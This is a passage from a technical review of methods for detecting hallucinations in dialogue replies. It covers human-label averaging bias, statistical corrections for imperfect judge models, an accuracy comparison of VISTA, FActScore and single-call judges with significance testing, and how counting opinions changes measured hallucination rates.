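People may also pass a faulty reply because most of it is right. *Averaging Bias* tests whether human labels follow the strict rule that one unsupported sentence fails the whole text. It uses four collections of summaries, in which each summary has a single label. Five judge models rated every sentence as faithful (1) or not (0), and the researchers calculated the lowest and average rating for each summary. If the labels followed the strict rule, they should track the lowest rating more closely than the average.

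In two of the collections, the labels correlated more strongly with the average rating than with the lowest rating for all five judges. In the other two, this was true for three of the five. The differences were often small. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, the correlations on the AggreFact-Other collection were 0.24 for the average and 0.19 for the lowest rating.

Inaccurate judges could produce the same pattern, since a single false alarm lowers the minimum rating to zero but barely changes the average. The researchers therefore had a person label 492 sentences, and calculated that the judges' error rates were too low to explain the result. Results on HaluEval, the other collection on which all five judges agreed, are weak evidence about how people judge. Chen and colleagues classify it as a test set without human-verified labels, in which a model produced the hallucinations on request.

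In AggreFact-Other, 40% of the summaries labeled faithful had at least one sentence that all five judges rejected, compared with 2% to 14% in the other collections. An annotator checked 78 such sentences across the four collections and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The pattern also appeared within single sentences. On two further datasets, human labels for a sentence followed the average rating of its claims more closely than the lowest rating, regardless of which judge rated them.

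That last result is the most relevant to dialogue, where replies are often only a sentence or two long. It is consistent with the 34 turns in which Lewis and colleagues found facts that the original annotators had wrongly accepted, although it doesn't prove that averaging was the cause. Where annotators do average, a strict detector's correct flags count as false alarms and lower its score. This probably affects methods that check every claim more than a judge that also forms an overall impression.

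### Correcting a measured rate

With good labels for even a modest sample, researchers can correct the hallucination rate that an imperfect detector reports. The formula given earlier was m = rh + f(1 − h), with m for the measured rate, h for the true rate, r for recall and f for the share of false flags among supported items. Solving for h gives

h = (m − f)/(r − f) = (m + s − 1)/(r + s − 1).

Here s = 1 − f is the specificity, the share of supported items that the detector passes. Recall is called sensitivity in this context. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for judge models.

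Llama-3.1-70B's verdicts on the 888 claims show how large the correction can be.

| Human label | Llama flags the claim | Llama passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified | 279 | 191 | 470 |
| Verified | 16 | 402 | 418 |
| Total | 295 | 593 | 888 |

Llama flags 295 claims, or 33.2%, while the human labels put the share of unverified claims at 52.9%. Its sensitivity is 279/470, or 59.4%, and its specificity is 402/418, or 96.2%. The corrected rate is

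h = (0.332 + 0.962 − 1)/(0.594 + 0.962 − 1) = 0.294/0.556 = 52.9%.

The exact match is not evidence that the correction works, because both error rates come from the same human labels as the 52.9%. The formula just reverses the arithmetic that produced the 33.2%. It would return 52.9% for any detector on this sample that flags unverified and verified claims at different rates.

The correction becomes useful on new text that people haven't labeled. Suppose Llama flags 25% of 10,000 new claims. With the error rates above, the corrected rate is 38%. This estimate is uncertain both because the new claims are a sample and because the error rates are estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, account for both. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

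√[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − h)²s(1 − s)/k₀ + h²r(1 − r)/k₁] / (r + s − 1),

where n is the number of new claims, and k₀ and k₁ are the numbers of verified and unverified claims in the labeled sample, called the calibration sample. For the invented example, the 95% interval is 38% plus or minus 4 points. With a calibration sample of only 100 claims of each kind, it would be plus or minus 8. Claims from the same reply tend to share errors, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

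If a detector is weak, it may be better to have people label a random sample of the new claims and use the rate they find than to correct the detector's estimate. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected estimate is more precise for the same number of human labels, even if the detector can process unlimited text. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. At a true rate of 53%, Llama-3.1-70B doesn't meet the condition, so the human labels alone would give a more precise estimate. GPT-5, with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 92% on the same claims, does meet it, and the correction would cut the variance by about 40%. But on Chatbot Arena, where judges predict which of two answers people prefer, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested met the condition.

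### When the correction fails

The new text may have a different hallucination rate from the calibration sample, but the detector's error rate on verified claims must be the same in both, and so must its error rate on unverified claims. Lee and colleagues consider this plausible when the judge and the prompt don't change, but a different mix of claims can change the error rates. Llama-3.1-70B flags 70% of opinions but only 52% of claims that lack evidence. Suppose a technical assistant never gives opinions, and 40% of its claims lack evidence. Llama would flag about 23% of all the assistant's claims, and the correction based on VISTA's sample would estimate the rate at 35% instead of 40%.

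The danger is greater when researchers compare two systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judge models mark answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw scores from Mistral Large put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened the false gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where 1 is no better than chance.

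Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the human-labeled rate in the calibration sample and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on the new text and its rate on that sample. The fraction is smaller for a worse judge, so the estimate relies more on the human labels. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of a 15-point lead was too large.

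Fiedler prefers PPI++ because shared error rates are risky. Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because PPI-type methods become biased if the calibration sample's true rate differs from that of the new text. Researchers can avoid much of this conflict by drawing the calibration sample at random from the replies they want to measure, separately for each system. This takes more labeling, but the sample's mix of claims and true rate then differ from those of the full set of replies only by chance. Fiedler also recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with intervals, and making weaker claims when either measure is low or differs between systems.

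A correction can only recover the rate the annotators would have found, which reflects their rules and their mistakes. For the 227 relabeled turns, a perfect correction would put the share of unverified turns at 64% with the original labels and 83% with the new ones.

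## How the three methods compare on the same conversations

Lewis and colleagues ran VISTA, the whole-reply judge and their modified version of FActScore on the same 3,868 labeled turns from FaithDial, BEGIN, AIS and FADE. They tested eight language models, using each one for every step of all three methods. They used the same prompts for every model, tuned none of them on the test data and ran each experiment once. GPT-5 ran with default or low reasoning effort, and five of the open-weight models ran in a compressed form to save memory. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are more useful for comparing the methods than for estimating how accurate a detector can be today.

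The test sets label turns, while VISTA and FActScore label claims, so Lewis and colleagues count a turn as hallucinated if any of its claims is unverified. Belikova and Rykov treat such a conversion as part of what a score measures, because a different rule would give the same detector a different accuracy. A program can't do the reverse and recover claim verdicts from a judge's single answer about a turn.

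The table gives accuracy in percent, in the order VISTA / FActScore / judge.

| Model | AIS | BEGIN | FaithDial | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.2 / 59.2 / 57.4 | 87.2 / 71.0 / 70.0 | 79.5 / 67.0 / 64.7 | 63.4 / 59.9 / 59.5 |
| GPT-4o | 63.0 / 56.8 / 56.8 | 83.2 / 65.8 / 70.4 | 80.0 / 62.8 / 60.4 | 64.2 / 55.9 / 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6 / 58.8 / 53.2 | 84.6 / 59.8 / 70.8 | 81.7 / 63.8 / 55.5 | 65.3 / 57.8 / 62.1 |
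| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.4 / 56.0 / 55.8 | 77.4 / 53.0 / 79.0 | 72.4 / 54.6 / 72.9 | 65.1 / 56.7 / 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.2 / 51.6 / 51.8 | 73.8 / 53.8 / 61.0 | 65.2 / 54.6 / 48.2 | 62.4 / 54.9 / 45.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.4 / 53.2 / 46.4 | 80.6 / 64.4 / 46.8 | 75.7 / 58.4 / 35.9 | 64.8 / 57.3 / 47.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.6 / 56.2 / 53.2 | 80.6 / 64.4 / 70.2 | 75.1 / 58.2 / 56.5 | 64.8 / 56.2 / 57.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.6 / 52.6 / 48.8 | 72.0 / 53.8 / 57.4 | 72.0 / 48.4 / 46.4 | 66.0 / 45.9 / 41.6 |
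| Average | 61.8 / 55.6 / 52.9 | 79.9 / 60.8 / 65.7 | 75.2 / 58.5 / 55.1 | 64.5 / 55.5 / 54.7 |
| Estimated majority baseline | 52–59 | 66–77 | 71–79 | about 72 |

VISTA has the highest accuracy in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and test set. The judge leads in the other two, both with Llama-3.1-70B, by 1.6 points on BEGIN and 0.5 on FaithDial. Of the two baselines, FActScore is more accurate than the judge in 19 combinations, mostly on AIS and FaithDial, and less accurate in 12, half of them on BEGIN, with one tie.

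FActScore's average on FaithDial is only about three points above the judge's, so splitting replies into claims seems to gain little on its own. This is a little surprising, because splitting should help most when a reply mixes supported and unsupported content, and such replies are common in Wizard of Wikipedia, the source of FaithDial's conversations. Dziri and colleagues cite an earlier audit of Wizard of Wikipedia in which 42.3% of the replies were partly hallucinated and 19.7% entirely.

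### Comparison with a constant answer

On FADE, about 72% of the replies contain no planted error, so a program that passed every reply would score about 72%. That is higher than all 24 FADE results in the table, including VISTA's best, 66.0%. On FaithDial, a program that flagged every reply would score somewhere between 71% and 79%. VISTA exceeds that range with GPT-5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and neither baseline exceeds it with any model. VISTA does better on BEGIN, where six of its eight results are above the estimated range, and on AIS, where seven are. Over all four test sets, 16 of VISTA's 32 results are above the range, compared with one for FActScore and one for the judge. The ranges are estimates, so a small lead, such as 77.4% against 77%, means little.

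VISTA may also benefit from flagging more replies. Its extraction prompt covers implied claims as well as stated ones, so a turn has more chances to fail. Extra flags raise accuracy when most replies are hallucinated. Suppose a detector flags another 10 of every 100 replies at random. If 75% of the replies are hallucinated, on average 7.5 of the new flags are right and 2.5 are wrong, so accuracy rises by five points. On FADE, where 27.5% are hallucinated, the same change lowers accuracy by 4.5 points.

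VISTA's leads partly fit this explanation. On average, it beats FActScore by 19 points on BEGIN and 17 on FaithDial, but by only 9 on FADE and 6 on AIS. It beats the judge by 14 points on BEGIN, 20 on FaithDial, 10 on FADE and 9 on AIS. If extra flags were the whole explanation, though, VISTA would lose on FADE.

FaithDial and FADE are skewed in opposite directions by about the same amount, so averaging a method's accuracy on the two largely cancels the benefit of flagging more or fewer replies. Flagging replies at random averages about 50%, whatever the rate of flagging. Over the eight models, VISTA averages 70%, FActScore 57% and the judge 55%, so VISTA must be better at telling hallucinated replies from the rest, at least as these datasets label them. With Llama-3.1-70B, however, VISTA leads the judge by only about one point (68.7% against 67.6%).

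The same average casts doubt on some of VISTA's largest gains. Lewis and colleagues report that VISTA helps small open-weight models most, and suggest that these models cope better with several narrow tasks than with one broad one. But the judge averages 47% with Llama-3.1-8B, 44% with Mistral-7B and 42% with Qwen3-32B, all worse than guessing. A judge that merely understood the task poorly should score close to 50%. Formatting may be one cause, because the judge prompt requires a verdict in JSON, and the scoring program might count a malformed verdict as an error. FActScore also gives the model narrow tasks, yet it averages only 47% with Mistral-7B.

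FADE's low scores probably come mostly from false alarms. Das and colleagues modeled their planted errors on those they had found in GPT-2's replies. About four fifths of GPT-2's errors introduced a name that no fact in the knowledge graph supported, which a check against the graph should usually catch. If VISTA with DeepSeek-V3 caught every planted error, its accuracy of 65.3% would mean it also flagged about 48% of the unaltered replies. Many of these flags may be justified, because those replies can contain opinions and unsupported facts. Belikova and Rykov also warn that performance on constructed errors may not carry over to errors models make on their own.

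Turn accuracy hides large differences in how well the models classify single claims. On the 888 relabeled claims, VISTA matches the human annotators' labels 81.5% of the time with GPT-5, 79.7% with DeepSeek-V3 and 65.4% with Mistral-7B, compared with 47% for always answering "verified". The corresponding macro-F1 scores are 69%, 67% and 44%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 84.1% turn accuracy on this sample, although Llama's claim accuracy is five percentage points higher. A model gets the right verdict on a turn with several unverified claims if it flags any one of them, so mislabeling the others does not affect its turn score.

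### Which differences are significant

To test whether VISTA's leads could be chance, Lewis and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares two detectors on the same items. It ignores the turns on which both are right or both are wrong. If only the first detector is right on b turns and only the second on c turns, then

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c).

On FADE with GPT-4o, VISTA alone is right on 68 turns and the judge alone on 53. That gives χ² = 14²/121 = 1.6, below the 3.84 that a difference must exceed to be significant at the usual 5% threshold. A gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.20).

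The paper's main table nevertheless marks this difference as significant, while the appendix correctly does not. The table also wrongly marks four other differences as significant: VISTA's lead over the judge on FADE with DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.08) and Llama-3.1-70B (p = 0.10), and its lead over FActScore on AIS with DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.81) and Mistral-7B (p = 0.10). By the appendix's p-values, VISTA is significantly better in 55 of its 64 comparisons with the baselines, not the 60 marked in the main table. Neither baseline is significantly better than VISTA in any comparison.

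The appendix has a more serious inconsistency for GPT-5. It puts VISTA 2.8 points ahead of the judge on AIS, but it also reports that only VISTA was right on 61 turns and only the judge on 77, which would put VISTA 3.2 points behind. The corresponding counts against FActScore are 64 for VISTA and 89 for FActScore. Both pairs of counts imply that VISTA's accuracy is 54.2%, not 60.2%, which would make it the least accurate of the three methods on AIS with GPT-5. On FaithDial, the counts imply about 71% for VISTA with GPT-5, not 79.5%, which would move it from just above the majority range to the bottom of it. Perhaps the counts come from an earlier run.

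FActScore's results on BEGIN also seem to contain a copying error. The appendix's counts imply accuracies of 66.8% with DeepSeek-V3, 59.8% with Llama-3.1-70B and 53.0% with Llama-3.1-8B, but the main table lists 59.8%, 53.0% and 53.8%, as if the values had moved up a row. The 53.8% matches Mistral-7B's score. If the appendix is right, VISTA would still be more accurate than FActScore with all three models, but its lead with the larger two would shrink by about seven points.

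These corrections don't change the general result, because most of the significant differences are far larger. But the GPT-5 figures matter most to anyone choosing a method for a strong model. If the counts are right, VISTA's average lead over FActScore with GPT-5 is only about four points, half the lead shown in the main table.

McNemar's test treats turns as independent, but turns from one FaithDial conversation may share the same difficulty, so the smallest p-values are probably too small. The test also can't detect label bias that favors one method.

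### What produces the gain

VISTA differs from each baseline in several ways at once.

| Feature | VISTA | Modified FActScore | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt includes the conversation | when extracting claims | no | yes |
| Splits the reply into claims | yes | yes | no |
| Prompts include worked examples | yes | yes | no |
| Remembers claims from earlier turns | yes | no | no |
| Sorts unverified claims by type | yes | no | no |

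Sorting unverified claims can't explain the gain in turn accuracy, because VISTA sorts a claim only after the claim has failed verification and the turn has been flagged. Sorting affects later verdicts only by determining which claims enter the memory.

To find out which of the other features matter, Lewis and colleagues removed some of them in turn. They ran these tests on FaithDial with DeepSeek-V3, the model with which VISTA was most accurate on that dataset.

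| Version | Accuracy | Change in correct turns (of 2,229) |
|---|---|---|
| Full VISTA | 81.7% | |
| Without accumulated claims | 81.7% | +1 |
| Without conversation history | 77.2% | −99 |
| Without worked examples | 70.2% | −257 |
| FActScore, for comparison | 63.8% | −400 |
| Judge, for comparison | 55.5% | −585 |

Removing the accumulated claims changed the result by only one turn, so the memory isn't responsible for VISTA's lead on FaithDial. Because FaithDial's labels depend only on the document, this result doesn't show whether the memory is useful in real conversations.

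The conversation history, which the extractor needs to resolve references, is worth about 4.5 points.

Without the conversation history, VISTA is very close to FActScore. Both methods split the whole turn without seeing the conversation, check each claim against the reference text and use prompts with examples. Yet this version of VISTA is still 13.5 points more accurate than FActScore. The two still differ in the wording of their prompts and the choice of examples, which probably account for more of VISTA's lead than the turn-by-turn design does. Lewis and colleagues credit both the use of context and examples suited to dialogue, but by their own figures the examples matter more.

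Four of the six examples in the verification prompt end in a rejection. Three of these concern preferences or the assistant's own mind: why people prefer a type of washing machine, that the assistant doesn't know how many dog breeds there are, and that its favorite painter is Monet. These examples teach the model to be strict about such statements, which suits FaithDial because its original replies often contain personal remarks that count as hallucinations.

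The judge's prompt contains no examples, so its comparison with VISTA is partly a comparison of prompts. When VISTA's examples are removed, its lead over the judge on FaithDial falls from 26 points to 15. That is still a large lead, but VISTA's accuracy is then 70.2%, slightly below the majority baseline. Lewis and colleagues didn't test giving the judge examples, and the result is hard to predict. On RAGTruth, Chen and colleagues' judge flagged more answers and became less accurate when its prompt was given examples and automatically revised. On FaithDial, where most replies are hallucinated, the same change might raise accuracy.

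These effects aren't necessarily additive, and they come from one model on one dataset. A stronger model may need fewer examples because the instructions alone are enough for it to handle personal remarks. GPT-5's smaller lead over FActScore would be consistent with this, but Lewis and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with GPT-5.

### Contradictions between turns

Self-contradiction is the kind of failure a turn-based method should be best at finding, but the relabeled sample contains only eight contradicted claims. GPT-5 recognized six of them and wrongly labeled 22 other claims as contradicted.

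Lewis and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with 250 contradictory and 250 consistent dialogues. The contradictions came from a collection of model-generated replies that Sato and colleagues published in 2024. With GPT-5, the default version of VISTA had an F1 of 24.9%, while the judge reached 89.1%. A program that called every dialogue contradictory would score 66.7%. VISTA's score means that it found between about 36 and 71 of the 250 contradictions, depending on how many false alarms it raised.

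VISTA can miss an obvious contradiction, such as when the assistant says its brother is out of town and later says he is in the city. No document supports the first claim, so VISTA adds it to its memory only if the model labels it an opinion. Otherwise, VISTA has nothing to compare with the second claim.

Even with the first claim in the memory, the model that sorts the second one can't rule out that the assistant has two brothers, because it isn't given the conversation. Another reason for the failure is that the sorting prompt includes an example that classifies "The wizard has seen the Mona Lisa" as an opinion because it concerns personal experience. A model that follows this example may label the claim about the brother an opinion too, without looking for a conflict.

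VISTA still flags the turn because the claim is unverified. But it would also flag a consistent remark about the brother, so the flag alone doesn't help find contradictions.

VISTA+ctx, which adds the full conversation to the verification and sorting prompts, raised GPT-5's F1 to 86.1%. That is three points below the judge, but with 500 dialogues the gap could be due to chance. With GPT-5, a single judge call on the whole conversation did at least as well as the longer procedure. The judge doesn't lead with every model, though, and VISTA+ctx beats it in part of the comparison.

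The default version leaves out the conversation partly because early trials suggested that longer prompts made the models' verdicts more variable. That may be reasonable for checking replies against documents, where the extra context made little difference, but it is a poor choice for a system that talks mainly about itself or the user. A separate judge call that checks only for contradictions would be an alternative to putting the whole conversation into every claim check, and it would take little compute.

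### Other comparisons of detectors

An independent test of the same three methods on the same dialogues would be the best check on these results, but the broad comparisons published in 2026 don't include one. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, one of which, CoQA, consists of conversational questions and answers. The detectors work without a reference text, so they don't include FActScore or a judge that reads the evidence. The results are still useful for judging how far a ranking of detectors carries over from one setting to another.

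These detectors look for signs that the model is unsure of its answer. Some need only text, and either ask the model how confident it is or have it answer the same question five more times and measure how much the answers differ. Others use the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. A third group uses the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while writing, usually by training a small classifier to recognize hallucinations from them.

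Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label each answer by comparing it with known correct answers. They then measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scores give 50%. A detector can raise its accuracy, but not its AUROC, by flagging more answers when hallucinations are common, so AUROC avoids the problem of skewed labels in the VISTA comparison. But it requires a graded score, which a judge that answers only yes or no doesn't provide.

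No group of detectors was best everywhere. For answers from Llama-3.2-3B, the average AUROC was 66.5% for detectors that use probabilities, 66.1% for those that use only text and 65.9% for those that use hidden states. Individual methods differed much more, and their ranking could reverse depending on which model wrote the answers. This happened with PRISM and MIND, two classifiers that read hidden states, on RAGTruth, which contains answers based on retrieved passages. PRISM reached 80.2% and MIND 65.2% when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, but PRISM fell to 60.3% and MIND rose to 79.2% when Qwen3-8B wrote them.

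In *OpenHalDet*, the model writes the answers and supplies the signals that the detector uses, whereas in the VISTA comparison it checks a fixed set of replies. Changing the model can alter the ranking in the VISTA comparison too, as the judge's results with Llama-3.1-70B show. A team planning to use a detector with a newer model would benefit from repeating the comparison on a sample of its own conversations.

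Belikova and Rykov regard splitting text into claims as part of the detector, because it determines what gets checked and how many claims go into the score. Claim-level scores from different papers can therefore differ even if the checking is equally good. Belikova and Rykov suggest converting the claim verdicts to a fixed unit, such as the sentence, to reduce the effect of splitting. Lewis and colleagues do this with turns, which makes their comparison fairer than one between FActScore's share of supported claims and a judge's error rate. The conversion doesn't remove the effect entirely, since an extractor that lists more claims still gives each turn more chances to fail.

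### Cost

The judge needs one model call per turn. The relabeled turns contain 3.9 claims on average, so atomic checking needs about five calls per turn, one to extract the claims and one more for each claim it checks. VISTA makes another call for every claim that fails. With 53% of the claims unverified, this adds about two calls, bringing the total to about seven. A conversation with ten assistant turns therefore takes 10 calls with the judge, about 49 with atomic checking and about 70 with VISTA.

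Each VISTA call also includes its own instructions and worked examples, and the program sends the reference text again for every claim. With short snippets this adds little text, but with a long document the repeated reference text could easily be the largest part of the input. VISTA+ctx also repeats the conversation in every verification and sorting call, so it processes more text per turn as the conversation gets longer.

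The memory slows VISTA down as well. The judge model can check all ten turns at once because none of its verdicts depends on another. VISTA has to finish checking and sorting one turn before it can check the next. It can extract the claims from all turns at once and check all the claims within a turn in parallel, but ten turns still require about 21 sequential steps. On AIS and BEGIN, where only the final turn has a label, VISTA also has to process the earlier turns, or its memory will be empty.

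Lewis and colleagues estimate that they spent about $1,000 on the closed models and made tens of thousands of calls in the whole study. The call estimate seems too low, because at the rates above, the three methods together need about 50,000 calls per model for 3,868 turns, or about 400,000 for all eight models.

A team that needs only a pass-or-fail verdict can run VISTA with considerably fewer model calls. On FaithDial, VISTA was just as accurate without the accumulated claims, and without a memory it doesn't need to sort the failed claims. That leaves about five calls per turn, the same as atomic checking, and the program can process all turns at once. It can also stop checking a turn as soon as one claim fails, though it then won't produce a full list of the turn's errors. If failures were spread evenly over the claims, a turn with four claims would then need about three calls on average,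 including the one for extraction.

Li and colleagues measured how long each of their detectors that don't use evidence took to check 100 answers, including collecting its signals. Methods that compare several answers to the same question consistently took longer than those that reuse probabilities or hidden states from the original answer. The extra answers were less worthwhile for question answering, the category that includes the conversational dataset, than for mathematical reasoning and code. The faster methods need access to the internals of the model that wrote the reply, so they can't check the human-written replies in FaithDial and FADE.

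## How opinions change the measured result

A detector cannot verify an opinion, such as "the Eiffel Tower is loveliest at dusk", against a source passage, so its developers have to decide how to score it. They can count opinions as hallucinations, leave them out of the calculation, or give them a separate label. On one set of human-labeled claims, leaving opinions out instead of counting them as hallucinations raises the share of supported claims by 16 percentage points.

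| Policy | Systems and test sets | What happens to the remark about dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Count opinions | FActScore, AIS, BEGIN, FaithDial | unsupported, unless the source contains it |
| Count opinions as missing evidence | FineDialFact | "not enough information" |
| Leave opinions out | VeriScore, TEA-Bench, FADE | no effect on the result |
| Label opinions separately | DialFact, VISTA | "non-verifiable" in DialFact, "out-of-scope" in VISTA |

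Lewis and colleagues say that all four of their test sets count anything a document can't verify as a hallucination. That description fits AIS, BEGIN and FaithDial, but FADE's labels mark factual errors about entities and the relations between them, so an opinion doesn't count against a reply in FADE. Lewis and colleagues' own method, VISTA, labels opinions separately when it judges individual claims, but it still fails any turn that contains an opinion.

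### Reasons for each policy

Counting opinions as facts lowers a biography's score only slightly. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI and classified five as subjective. If that share holds for all of its unsupported facts, leaving out the subjective ones would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 73%. One of the five is a prediction that the achievements of the actor Chadwick Boseman will prove as heroic as those of the characters he played. Wikipedia quotes this sentence from a writer at *The Guardian*, but PerplexityAI dropped the attribution. With the attribution, the sentence would have been a supported fact about what the writer wrote.

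Conversation contains far more of this material. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022) reports that more than 60% of the replies in three dialogue datasets were hallucinated. Much of the hallucinated content was subjective, such as feelings, beliefs and personal experiences. People wrote the Wizard of Wikipedia replies, so some of those experiences were presumably real. In FaithDial, Dziri and colleagues still count them as hallucinations, because a system trained on such replies learns to invent a personality. They define the user as a human who may chat about anything and the assistant as a bot that may use only the supplied text. The bot can still express an opinion that the text supports, and roughly a third of the faithful replies do so.

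The argument for leaving opinions out is that a score should measure factual reliability, not style. *VeriScore* criticizes FActScore and SAFE for extracting everything, including unverifiable statements such as "I am 1000% better", which then count against the model. The effect depends on the task. GPT-4 averaged 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies, 0.92 in replies to prompts that people had given ChatGPT, and 0.03 in creative stories. A score that counts every unverifiable sentence as a failure would rate the stories as almost entirely hallucinated.

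Even so, a reply full of opinions can score badly under VeriScore, because the score also rewards the number of supported claims. VeriScore computes an F1 from precision P, the share of extracted claims that are supported, and recall R = min(S/K, 1), where S is the number of supported claims and K is the median number of claims in the tested models' replies in the same domain. Suppose K is 4 and a reply has one supported fact and three opinions. Then P is 1, R is 0.25 and the F1 is 0.4. Adding three opinions to four supported facts would not lower the score, but a reply with only opinions would score zero. The policy remains in use with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims. It sets K to the median number of supported claims, which is a somewhat easier target.

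With a single label for opinions and missing evidence, annotators don't have to agree on where opinion begins. In DialFact, annotators agreed better on the final three labels (alpha of 0.68 for human-written responses and 0.58 for generated ones) than on whether a response was verifiable (0.49). Gupta and colleagues explain that annotators who disagreed about whether a remark like the one on the greatest rock band was verifiable still typically chose "not enough information". The students who labeled the VISTA sample reached an alpha of 0.83 even with a separate label for opinions, so training or a clearer list of claims may make the distinction workable.

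### The supported share of 888 claims

The VISTA sample contains 418 verified claims, 213 that lack evidence, 227 opinions, 22 abstentions and eight contradicted claims. The percentages that Lewis and colleagues print beside these counts don't match them. For example, they give 45.7% for verified claims, but the counts work out to 47.1%. The calculations below use the counts.

| Claims included | Calculation | Supported share |
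|---|---|---|
| All | 418/888 | 47.1% |
| All except opinions | 418/661 | 63.2% |
| All except opinions and abstentions | 418/639 | 65.4% |

Of the 639 factual claims in the last row, 33.3% lack evidence and 1.3% contradict it. With the same labels, the hallucination rate for this sample is 53% if every unverified claim counts as a hallucination and about 1% if only refuted claims count. The sample doesn't represent dialogue in general, partly because a model selected some of the conversations, but the arithmetic applies to any sample. If s is the supported share of all claims and o is the share of opinions, the supported share without opinions is s/(1 − o).

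Excluding opinions raises a system's score more when they make up a larger share of its statements, which can change how two systems rank. Suppose one hypothetical assistant makes 100 factual claims, 65 of them supported, and another makes 50 factual claims, 35 of them supported, and adds 50 opinions. The first assistant leads by 65% to 35% if opinions count as unsupported claims, but the second leads by 70% to 65% if they are excluded.

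Something similar happens in TEA-Bench, where Sui and colleagues simulated users who want practical steps and users who want sympathy first. Without tools, Qwen3-Next-80B hallucinated in 47% of its replies to the practical users and 36% of its replies to those who wanted sympathy. The second rate seems to be lower because the model gave those users fewer facts, not because it was more reliable. Among replies with factual content, the rates were 61% and 64%, respectively.

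Excluding personal remarks affects some parts of DialFact more than others. Of the 6,224 machine-generated responses in its test set, 2,446 are supported, or 39%. Without the 1,305 personal remarks, the share rises to 50%. For the 5,585 human-written responses, it rises only from 26.7% to 27.1%, because Gupta and colleagues had asked the writers for factual responses. The mix of labels reflects how they built the dataset, so none of these shares is a natural rate of hallucination.

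This calculation isn't possible for FineDialFact, because Chen and colleagues gave 522 of its 1,000 claims the label that covers both opinions and claims with missing evidence. If none of these are opinions, the supported share of factual claims is 38% (381 of 1,000). If all of them are, it is 80% (381 of 478). The published labels aren't detailed enough to narrow this range.

The effect on whole turns is harder to calculate. The VISTA sample averages one opinion per turn, and a single opinion is enough to fail a turn. In the relabeling, 18 turns changed from supported to unsupported mainly because of opinions or uncertainty. Excusing both would raise the number of passing turns from 38 to at least 56 out of 227, or from 17% to 25%. Other turns may also have failed only because of opinions, but the published breakdown doesn't cover them.

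A detector's measured accuracy also falls when its policy differs from the one used to label the data. A flawless detector that excused opinions and abstentions would pass those 18 turns, and each would count as an error under VISTA's labels. Its accuracy could be at most 92.1%, slightly below the 92.5% that VISTA reaches with GPT-5.

### Telling opinions from unsupported facts

A detector that counts opinions only has to separate verified claims from all others, but one that excuses opinions must also distinguish them from unsupported facts, because any fact it mislabels as an opinion drops out of the score. Lewis and colleagues show how much harder the second task is by publishing each model's labels for the 888 claims alongside the human labels.

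The people in that study labeled 470 claims as unverified. Of these, 221 are factual claims that lack evidence or contradict it.

| Model running VISTA | Flags an unverified claim of any kind (of 470) | Labels an unverified factual claim as a factual failure (of 221) | Labels an unverified factual claim as an opinion (of 221) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 411 (87%) | 159 (72%) | 20 (9%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 396 (84%) | 153 (69%) | 14 (6%) |
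| GPT-4o | 395 (84%) | 139 (63%) | 22 (10%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 355 (76%) | 88 (40%) | 47 (21%) |
| Mistral-7B | 335 (71%) | 14 (6%) | 108 (49%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 307 (65%) | 56 (25%) | 58 (26%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 304 (65%) | 80 (36%) | 29 (13%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 279 (59%) | 88 (40%) | 28 (13%) |

Mistral-7B ranks in the middle of the table when opinions count, but it almost never identifies a factual failure. It passes 96 of the 221 claims as verified. It flags most of the rest but labels them opinions, including 105 of the 213 claims that lack evidence. A team that used it to find unsupported facts and ignored the claims it labeled opinions would see only 14 of the 221 claims.

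GPT-5 and Mistral-7B each correctly label 175 of the 227 opinions, but GPT-5 also applies the label to 23 other claims and Mistral-7B to 143. Nearly half of Mistral-7B's opinion labels are therefore wrong. Testing the models only on genuine opinions would have missed this problem. Checking 50 claims that a detector has labeled as opinions would reveal the difference quickly. At the error rates in this sample, about 22 of Mistral-7B's 50 labels would be wrong, compared with about six of GPT-5's.

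These errors also distort the share of claims counted as supported. With opinions included, that share is 47% by the human labels, 50% by GPT-5's and 58% by Mistral-7B's. Without the claims each labeled as opinions, it is 63% by the human labels, 64% by GPT-5's and 90% by Mistral-7B's, so Mistral-7B's error grows from 11 points to 27. GPT-5's estimate is close partly because its mistakes offset each other. It mislabels 20 unsupported facts as opinions and 25 opinions as unsupported facts.

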